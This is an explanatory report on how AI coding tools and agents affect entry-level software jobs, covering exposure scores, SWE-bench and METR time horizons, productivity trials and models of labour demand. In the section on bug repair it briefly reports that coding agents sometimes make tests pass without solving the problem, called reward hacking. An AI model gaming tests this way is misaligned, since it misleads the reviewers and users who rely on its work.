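# AI coding tools, entry-level software jobs and the computing curriculum, 2025–2026

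## Entry-level software work and how economists measure AI's effect on it

AI coding tools write, explain, test and repair software from instructions in ordinary language. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes the program. A coding agent carries out a whole task, such as adding a feature or tracing a fault, by editing the files and running the tests. Both run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and code. Much of what these tools do well is work that companies used to give to programmers in entry-level, or junior, jobs, which are open to applicants with little or no paid experience.

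In the United States, young people's employment in software occupations weakened after 2022, while AI coding tools were improving. Economists, employers and universities have since argued over what has happened to entry-level jobs, how much of it AI caused, and what computing students should now learn.

### Junior and senior developers

New developers start with small tasks, such as fixing minor bugs, building routine features that someone else has designed, testing existing code, and writing boilerplate, the near-identical code that most programs need for tasks like connecting to a database. Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight software job-seekers and six senior engineers in South Korea for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* and report that AI is taking over minor bug fixes, routine implementation and debugging.

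A senior developer also writes code, but spends much of the week deciding what to build, fitting the parts of a system together, checking colleagues' work and training newcomers. Even for developers in general, writing new code is a small part of the job. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 non-managerial developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 about sixteen activities. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the working week, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. These shares are rough, because only 8% of invited developers replied and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. An AI system that wrote every new feature would still leave these developers with most of their work. It would do a larger share of the job of someone who mainly receives small coding tasks.

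Yu and Moon describe the path from junior to senior as an apprenticeship, drawing on the learning theorists Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger. Newcomers join a working group, begin with tasks where a mistake does little harm, and take on more responsibility as they improve. Much of the teaching happens in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it enters the product. One senior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) described keeping review comments short and linking to documentation that the junior could study. The experienced engineers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) expected juniors to ask questions, watch how the team worked and rewrite their code after criticism, but did not expect them to appreciate code quality at once.

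The knowledge a junior gains this way is mostly tacit. It comes from doing the work, and includes knowing which parts of an old system are fragile or when a customer's request conceals a different problem. A degree supplies codified knowledge, the kind that fits in a textbook. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge more readily than tacit knowledge, which would affect new graduates first. They offer this as a possible mechanism, without claiming to have proved it. Hiring managers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses AI heavily, seem to be moving in a compatible direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that managers there increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation.

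Payroll records rarely show how much a worker has learned, so researchers use substitutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat workers aged 22 to 25 as early-career, while other economists sort workers by job title. Age is easy to observe, but this range excludes people who start programming at 35 and includes 25-year-olds with four years' experience.

### From the hiring boom to coding agents

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021, while the pandemic kept much of work, shopping and schooling online. In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023 large employers started buying their staff coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests snippets of code for the programmer to accept or reject.

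Agents followed in 2025. Anthropic (2026) notes that most people still used Claude by conversing with it in mid-2025, but a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carried out by itself. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic also reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

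ChatGPT cannot have caused a fall in junior hiring that began in the summer of 2022. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal point out that models could do very little in 2022, and that a direct effect of AI is more plausible by 2024, when models were more capable and more widely used.

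### AI exposure

Since few data sets record which workers use AI, most studies compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already doing. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the most widely used version. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, and asked of each task whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 each assigned the labels:

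- E0: no such saving is possible.
- E1: the model alone, through a chat window, can deliver the saving.
- E2: the saving needs extra software around the model, for instance a search tool for the firm's own records.

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores, and tasks that O\*NET marks as core count double. The usual score, β (beta), gives an E1 task one point, an E2 task half a point and an E0 task nothing. The table applies the method to an invented programming job with five tasks. The last two columns illustrate a different kind of score, based on actual use.

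| Task | Weight | Label and β points | Share of working time | Recorded AI use and points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write new code to a specification | 2 | E1: 1 | 40% | Automated: 1 |
| Correct faults in existing code | 2 | E1: 1 | 30% | Complementary: 0.5 |
| Search the firm's records for how an old program works | 2 | E2: 0.5 | 15% | Too little to count: 0 |
| Write a user guide | 1 | E1: 1 | 5% | Too little to count: 0 |
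| Train users face to face | 1 | E0: 0 | 10% | None: 0 |

The weighted points come to 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 out of a possible 8, so β is 0.75. A stricter score that counts only E1 tasks gives 0.63, and a looser one that counts E2 tasks in full gives 0.88. The choice of score greatly changes estimates for a whole economy. In the 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface, and just over 46% did when the estimate included current and likely future software built on the model.

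Economists also have records of what people use AI for, including Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In the first edition, Anthropic linked 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, which account for about 4% of American jobs. The index also separates automation from complementary use. In automation, the user hands over a task, such as writing a function, and takes the result. In complementary use, the user works through a task with the model or learns from the model, for example by asking why a test fails and then fixing the code personally.

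Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined the two approaches in March 2026 into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if a model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records show enough work-related use. The measure gives automated use full weight and complementary use half, then averages the tasks by working time. In the invented job, that gives 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%, compared with the 75% that β gives. The gap is wider for real computer and mathematical occupations, which together had 94% theoretical exposure and 33% observed exposure, although computer programmers, at 75%, had the highest observed score of any occupation. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check results slow adoption. The records also cover only one company's models, so a task that people do mainly with a competitor's tool looks less exposed than it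 is.

Neither sort of score measures whether workers gain or lose. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Their measure is also dated, because raters had to imagine a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it.

A more awkward limitation for studying junior jobs is that each occupation receives a single score. The raters had to picture a worker with average expertise, so a first-year programmer and a twenty-year veteran count as equally exposed. In a 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, however, Anthropic found that those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Because a single score can't capture differences in experience, the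 main employment studies sort workers by both age and exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, rank occupations by β, divide them into quintiles, and follow each age group within each quintile.

### Layoffs, missing hires and unemployment

People use "displacement" both for workers who lose a job to AI and for workers who never get one. A firm's headcount falls when separations (dismissals, resignations and retirements) outnumber hires, but its number of young workers also falls as they age out of the group. If a firm has 40 developers aged 22 to 25 and ten of them turn 26 each year, it must hire ten more in that age group each year to keep the number at 40. If it stops hiring and dismisses nobody, it will have no developers in that age group after four years.

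So far, entry-level work seems to have weakened more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. Reduced hiring is harder to observe, because layoffs make news and dismissed workers can usually claim unemployment benefit, while a graduate whom no firm hired leaves hardly any trace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute weak employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs mainly to reduced hiring. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Those companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are a poor sample of employers in general but a reasonable place to look for early effects.

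The unemployment rate can miss this kind of displacement. It counts people who have no job and are looking for one, and the main US household survey, the Current Population Survey, assigns them to an occupation by their last job. A computing graduate who has never worked has no last job, so a shortage of first jobs in software need not raise the unemployment rate of software developers. Other graduates stop looking for work or go back to university, and may no longer count as unemployed. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, therefore checked separately whether exposed workers were leaving the labour force. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. Economists call graduates in jobs that do not normally require a degree underemployed, and track them with a separate measure.

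Employment can also grow in absolute terms while declining relative to other employment. Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that the number of coders in the United States kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly. Headlines about a "decline" in coding jobs may refer to a relative or an absolute decline. The best-known figure in the debate, the 19% reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is relative. It measures how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell short of the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as in less exposed ones.

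### Difference-in-differences and pre-trends

Most of the evidence on cause rests on difference-in-differences comparisons. Suppose that before an AI tool appears, 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones, and that three years later the numbers are 900 and 1,100. A before-and-after count shows a loss of 100 jobs in the exposed occupations. Difference-in-differences uses the less exposed group to estimate what would have happened without the tool, and subtracts that group's change from the exposed group's: −100 − (+100) = −200, or 20% of the starting level. The kept-pace shortfall instead compares the exposed group's final level with the 1,100 it would have reached had it kept pace with the less exposed group, and 900 is 18% below that.

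The subtraction isolates the tool's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe that directly, so economists check earlier years for a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening. If the exposed group had numbered 1,100 and the other group 900 three years before the tool, the same swing of 200 would already have happened once without it, and the later swing would probably be a continuation of that trend.

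The comparison group is a second weakness. If the 100 young people who did not get exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead, the calculation counts them twice, as a loss in one group and as growth in the other. The gap would then be 200, even though only 100 people had taken a different kind of job and none of them were out of work. The method also cannot detect anything that affects both groups equally.

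Massenkoff and McCrory used difference-in-differences to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among those whose jobs had no recorded exposure. They found that the gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and estimated that their test could detect a rise of about one percentage point. The result is therefore evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but it provides little information about graduates still waiting for a first job.

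The payroll data contain a pre-trend that ran in both directions. For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points by June 2026. The decline is therefore nearly twice as large when measured from the 2020 peak as when measured from before the pandemic, because 13 of the 30 points reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped when the gap returned to its old level, which it had roughly done by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. This is a good reply to the idea that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes that affected young office workers in the same period,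 including two that the researchers name, remote work and disrupted schooling.

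## How well AI writes software, and how much time it saves

AI tools could reduce junior hiring only if they could do a good part of juniors' work and saved employers time or money by doing it. In early 2023 a coding assistant offered a few lines or a single function at a time. By late 2026 coding agents were finishing well-specified tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. Measured time savings are much smaller than that change suggests, and in a well-known 2025 trial AI slowed developers down.

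### How a coding agent repairs a bug

Raymond and Dillon (2026) study GitHub Copilot in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. Copilot could complete code and answer questions about a program's errors, but the programmer still had to run the code and check whether it worked. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, explains that an agent can execute commands, so it can run and check the code too.

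Suppose a customer reports that an online shop rejects a discount code on the last day it should be valid. An agent would typically proceed like this:

1. It searches the program for the code that handles discounts, then opens the file that checks expiry dates and the tests for that file.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the program treats a discount as expired from the first minute of its last day. It writes a short test that reproduces the fault and confirms that the test fails.
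3. It edits the date comparison.
4. It runs the new test, which passes, and all the old ones, two of which now fail because gift vouchers use the same date check.
5. It reads the error messages, limits the change to discounts, and runs everything again until all the tests pass.
6. It returns the edited files with a summary, and a person reviews them.

Steps 4 and 5 are the main advance over an assistant, because they let the agent find its own mistakes and try again. They also depend on good tests. If the shop had no tests for gift vouchers, the agent would have broken the vouchers and returned the code change with every test passing.

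The report may also leave something out. If the shop sells in several time zones, somebody has to decide which time zone's midnight applies, and perhaps only the marketing department knows what the advertisement promised. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which AI tools struggle with local context, including business rules, team conventions and the history of a system's design. Agents also sometimes make a test pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking, and a careless reviewer will miss it.

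### SWE-bench

The best-known test of this skill is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They collected real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects on GitHub. The AI system receives one of these, along with the project's code as it stood at the time, and must change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has not seen. Tests that failed before the change must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

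Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* puts the best benchmark score at 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on a version of the benchmark that human reviewers had checked. Because top scores are now so close to the maximum, the research group Epoch AI compares newer models on an index that combines several software-engineering benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 164. These scores rank the models and are not percentages of tasks solved.

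Working software teams expect more from code than passing tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, either because the code quality was poor or because the changes broke the project's conventions. Junior developers' first submissions often fail review for the same reasons.

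### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long successful attempts take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete.

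METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and it is always much shorter.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
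|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 (27 to 170) |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's first estimates, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. The other figures come from METR's later, larger set of tasks and are listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds.

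Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost two and a half times, but the 80% horizon grew by less than half. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a shallow curve, with a k of about 0.6. The model would still fail about one time in three on a four-hour task, which is only a third as long as its 50% horizon. The 80% column is therefore more useful to an employer deciding whether to hand work over without close checking.

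METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra considered that forecast much too low.

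The exact horizons are uncertain, mainly because long tasks are expensive to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 task set, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by a forum writer using the name ErnestScribbler, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rapid growth is well established, but a statement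 such as "AI can do 12 hours of work" is only approximate.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have never seen the code. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since someone who knew the project might need much less time. This makes the measure more informative about junior than senior work, although the people timed average about five years' experience.

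### Performance on real assignments

Tasks that people assign at work are harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI tracks how much AI speeds up its work, reports how often agents finished its researchers' assignments without human help. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Researchers may have changed what they assigned over those months, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Success also varied widely by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems and 25% of those to write the code that lets users access a finished model.

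The investor Ramez Naam used such company data to estimate 80% horizons for real assignments. Faisal reports estimates of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

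AI models are particularly weak at work that requires judgment. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI designs useful. Developers can train models intensively on problems that a computer can check, which include much of coding, but training them to choose a good research question is harder. Judgment is also improving, though from a lower base. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest on the design task, reaching what METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

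The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected paid freelance projects and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Software is only one part of the index, so the rise is evidence about paid computer work in general, but it does show that AI has improved at much more than problems with automatic tests.

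### Productivity trials

Benchmarks test the AI alone. To learn how much a tool helps a person, researchers assign it at random to some developers or tasks and withhold it from others.

In an early experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server in JavaScript in 55.8% less time than those without it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, then studied ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, each of which gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot. Developers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Less experienced developers adopted Copilot more readily and gained more, but that may not protect their jobs if a firm can get the same output from fewer of them.

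METR's 2025 trial, however, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed that it had.

METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents. Both groups now seemed somewhat faster with AI, but neither result rules out no effect.

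| Trial | Developers | Difference with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one set task | 95 | 55.8% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | 4,867 | 26% more pull requests | about 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR follow-up, new developers | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

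Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks people were doing. Writing a small program from scratch suits a language model, since there is no existing system to break. METR's first group worked on large, mature projects, where they often already knew the solution and had to spend time instructing the AI, waiting for it and correcting its output. A newcomer to the same project would have had more to gain. The trials also measured different things. The number of completed pull requests rises when a developer splits the same work into smaller pieces, and time per task doesn't reflect changes in which tasks people choose to do.

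The tools also changed. Cui and colleagues tested an assistant from 2022 and 2023, while METR's follow-up included agents from late 2025. The best evidence that newer tools help more comes from a small sample, the ten developers who took part in both METR trials.

Selection bias was a serious problem in the follow-up. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer holds back those three, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate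 the true speedup, and calls them very weak evidence of how large it is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimates speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer.

### Adoption and reported savings

Most developers now use these tools. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. They cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. In Raymond and Dillon's sample of 5,414 multinational firms, 62% had adopted Copilot by mid-2025. Firms that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review went on to hire fewer junior coders. Agents have since spread quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the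 company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, and that developers were the largest group.

Workers as a whole still spend little of the working day using AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite surveys by Bick and colleagues in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. Respondents reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours, or about 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Giray and colleagues cite a higher estimate for developers of 3.6 hours a week, or 9% of a 40-hour week, from DX, a company that sells tools for tracking developers' work.

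Technical workers report much larger gains. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for less useful tasks, such as making elaborate charts, that they would otherwise skip. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may not be typical. They may also have overestimated their gains, as developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group.

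Output figures from AI companies also call for caution. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided a line of code is worth as much as before. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### From faster coding to a shorter working week

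AI can score highly on benchmarks but save developers little time, because the share of a week it saves is the share spent on suitable tasks multiplied by the share of time it saves on them. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, Microsoft developers spent 20% of their week coding new features and debugging, so even an agent that did both perfectly, without instructions or checking, could save no more than that.

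A developer using a real agent has to write instructions and check the result. Suppose a task would take the developer three hours alone, while writing the instructions takes 15 minutes and checking takes 30. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did on tasks of that length, and the developer does the whole task by hand whenever it fails, the average time is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.37 hours. The agent then saves 21% of the time on such tasks and about 4% of the week. With an 80% success rate, the average time is 1.35 hours, which saves 55% of the time on such tasks and 11% of the week.

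These times are invented, and the developer can do other work while the agent runs. Even so, the example shows that the same tool can affect different jobs unevenly. For a junior who spends 70% of the week on such tasks, the saving would be about 15% at the lower success rate and 39% at the higher one.

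## Why faster coding can raise or lower the number of jobs

A firm whose developers save a fifth of their time can employ fewer of them, or keep them all and produce more software. It can also change which people do which tasks. Raymond and Dillon combine these three responses in an equation for the labour a firm needs from one group of workers, such as junior software engineers:

L = m × T / a

Here T is the firm's total volume of software tasks, m is the share of them that goes to the group, and a is the number of tasks one worker in the group completes in a given time. A coding tool can change all three:

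- **Productivity (a).** Faster coding reduces the labour needed for each unit of software, although time spent reviewing and debugging the AI's code offsets some of the saving.
- **Scale (T).** If software costs less to make, the firm may take on more projects, which raises its demand for every group.
- **Task allocation (m).** A senior engineer may use the tool to write code that used to go to a junior, or developers may take over testing from a separate team.

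Suppose a tool makes a firm's juniors 25% more productive, the firm takes on 15% more work, and a tenth of the juniors' share of the total work moves to seniors. The firm then needs 0.9 × 1.15 / 1.25 = 0.83 times as many juniors, a fall of 17%. If the work grew by 50% instead, the firm would need 8% more juniors.

### The elasticity of demand for software

How much the work grows depends mainly on how customers respond to lower prices. The simplest case is an industry with only one kind of developer, so that no tasks can move between roles:

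1. AI lets each developer produce A times as much software, so the labour cost of a unit falls to 1/A of what it was.
2. Competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and the price also falls to 1/A of its old level.
3. Customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly they respond. If e is constant, the quantity they buy rises by a factor of A^e.
4. The industry must now produce A^e times as much with developers who each produce A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e−1).

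If productivity rises by a quarter (A = 1.25) and e is 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. If e is 1.5, it rises by about 12%. If e is 1, the two effects cancel, however large the productivity gain. The economist Imas gives an extreme example of inelastic demand in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten each, but customers want no more calculators than before, so the firm needs only one worker.

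The formula overstates employment because it treats developers' pay as the only cost of software. Suppose pay is 60% of the price and computers, marketing and other costs make up the rest. A 25% productivity gain then cuts the price by 12%, rather than the 20% given by the simple formula. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by 21%, which is less than the gain in productivity, so employment falls by 3%. The elasticity would have to be about 1.75 to keep the number of jobs constant. If firms kept the saving as profit instead of cutting prices, sales would not grow and employment would fall by 20%.

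### Evidence on demand

Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that real software output per US developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. The number of developers also grew, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen estimates that real software output grows by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, though Bessen considers the later series too short to be more than suggestive. If output keeps growing at 9.3%, the number of developers will rise by about 5% a year at the older rate of productivity growth and about 3% a year at the newer one.

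Bessen concludes that demand has been elastic for decades. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because customers would have bought more software even at constant prices as smartphones spread and commerce moved online. If falling prices explained all the growth in output, 3.9% productivity growth would imply an elasticity of about 2.3. If demand would have grown by 5% a year anyway, the elasticity would be about 1, and if it would have grown by 7% anyway, about 0.6. In that last case, background growth would keep the number of developer jobs rising unless productivity grew by more than roughly 15% a year, at which point the number would fall. Past job growth is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden jump in productivity than about those of the slow improvement of earlier decades.

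The elasticity of demand can also change over time, as Bessen describes in the textile industry. During the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour from making cloth, yet employment grew for decades because people bought so much more of it. By the mid-twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much and further productivity gains reduced employment.

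AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that demand for software is nowhere near saturated, since a modern car alone runs roughly a hundred million lines of code. Demand for food is more limited, which is why mechanisation cut farm employment. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also expects cheaper production to make new applications worthwhile, but leaves open whether total demand will grow proportionally more than costs fall.

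The value of A is uncertain too. AI as Normal Technology cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Customers buy working software, so the 30% is closer to the productivity gain that belongs in the formula. If so, both the threat to jobs and the possible growth in sales are much smaller than the increase in code suggests.

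### Juniors and seniors in the same firm

Suppose a firm's juniors spend 70% of their time coding and its seniors 30%, and AI doubles everyone's coding speed. Each unit of software then needs 65% as much junior labour (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65) and 85% as much senior labour (0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85). Output must rise by 54% (1/0.65 = 1.54) to keep the same number of junior jobs, but by only 18% (1/0.85 = 1.18) to keep the senior ones.

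| Rise in software output | Junior jobs | Senior jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | −15% |
| 20% | −22% | +2% |
| 40% | −9% | +19% |
| 60% | +4% | +36% |

Between the two thresholds, the firm hires more seniors and cuts juniors, so the total number of developers can hold steady while beginners find it much harder to get a job. If each group accounts for half the firm's costs and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 25%. The number of senior jobs then rises if the elasticity is above about 0.6, but the number of junior jobs rises only if it is above about 1.5. At an elasticity of 1, junior jobs fall by 13% and senior jobs rise by 13%.

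The 70% and 30% figures are invented. Raymond and Dillon estimated coding's share of a job from LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that started before Copilot's launch. Coding, including testing, documenting and debugging, made up 47% of the responsibilities described for software engineers, 22% for quality assurance engineers and 7% for systems engineers. These shares are based on what people wrote about their jobs, which may not match how they spent their time.

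The example also leaves out the cost of the AI, any change in wages, and the time people spend instructing the tool and checking its work. Seniors would do much of the checking, which would raise demand for them. The example also assumes that juniors and seniors keep doing the same tasks. If seniors used the tool to take over a fifth of the juniors' work, junior labour per unit of output would fall to 0.52, and output would have to rise by 92% to save the junior jobs. Finally, the example counts only what juniors produce now, but firms also hire them to become seniors later.

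### Why helping novices most can still reduce demand for them

An employer choosing who should do a task compares a junior using AI with a senior using AI, and the junior also takes up some of the senior's time. The junior is therefore not necessarily the better choice, even though less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones in the Copilot trials.

Suppose a junior costs $40 an hour and a senior $100. A task takes the junior ten hours, plus two hours of a senior's time to explain and review the work, so it costs $600. A senior working alone would need six and a half hours, at a cost of $650, so the firm gives the task to the junior. AI then cuts the time the junior needs for the task by 50% and the time the senior needs by 40%, but supervising the junior still takes two hours. The task now costs $400 if the junior does it and $390 if the senior does, so the firm gives it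 to the senior even though AI sped up the junior more. If AI also answered most of the junior's questions and cut supervision to one hour, the junior would again be the cheaper choice, at $300.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, so doing one task badly reduces the whole output. In this model, AI that takes over some tasks can make a worker more valuable by letting them concentrate on the rest. For example, a worker might have four tasks and eight hours, with the quality of each task equal to the hours spent on it. Spending two hours on each gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI does two of the tasks at quality 2, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64.

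This depends on the worker having other tasks to concentrate on. Imas points out that a firm gains most from automating the last task in a job, because it can then save the entire wage. When AI writes the code, seniors still have plenty of other work, but a junior hired mainly to write small pieces of code has much less, unless the firm changes the job.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

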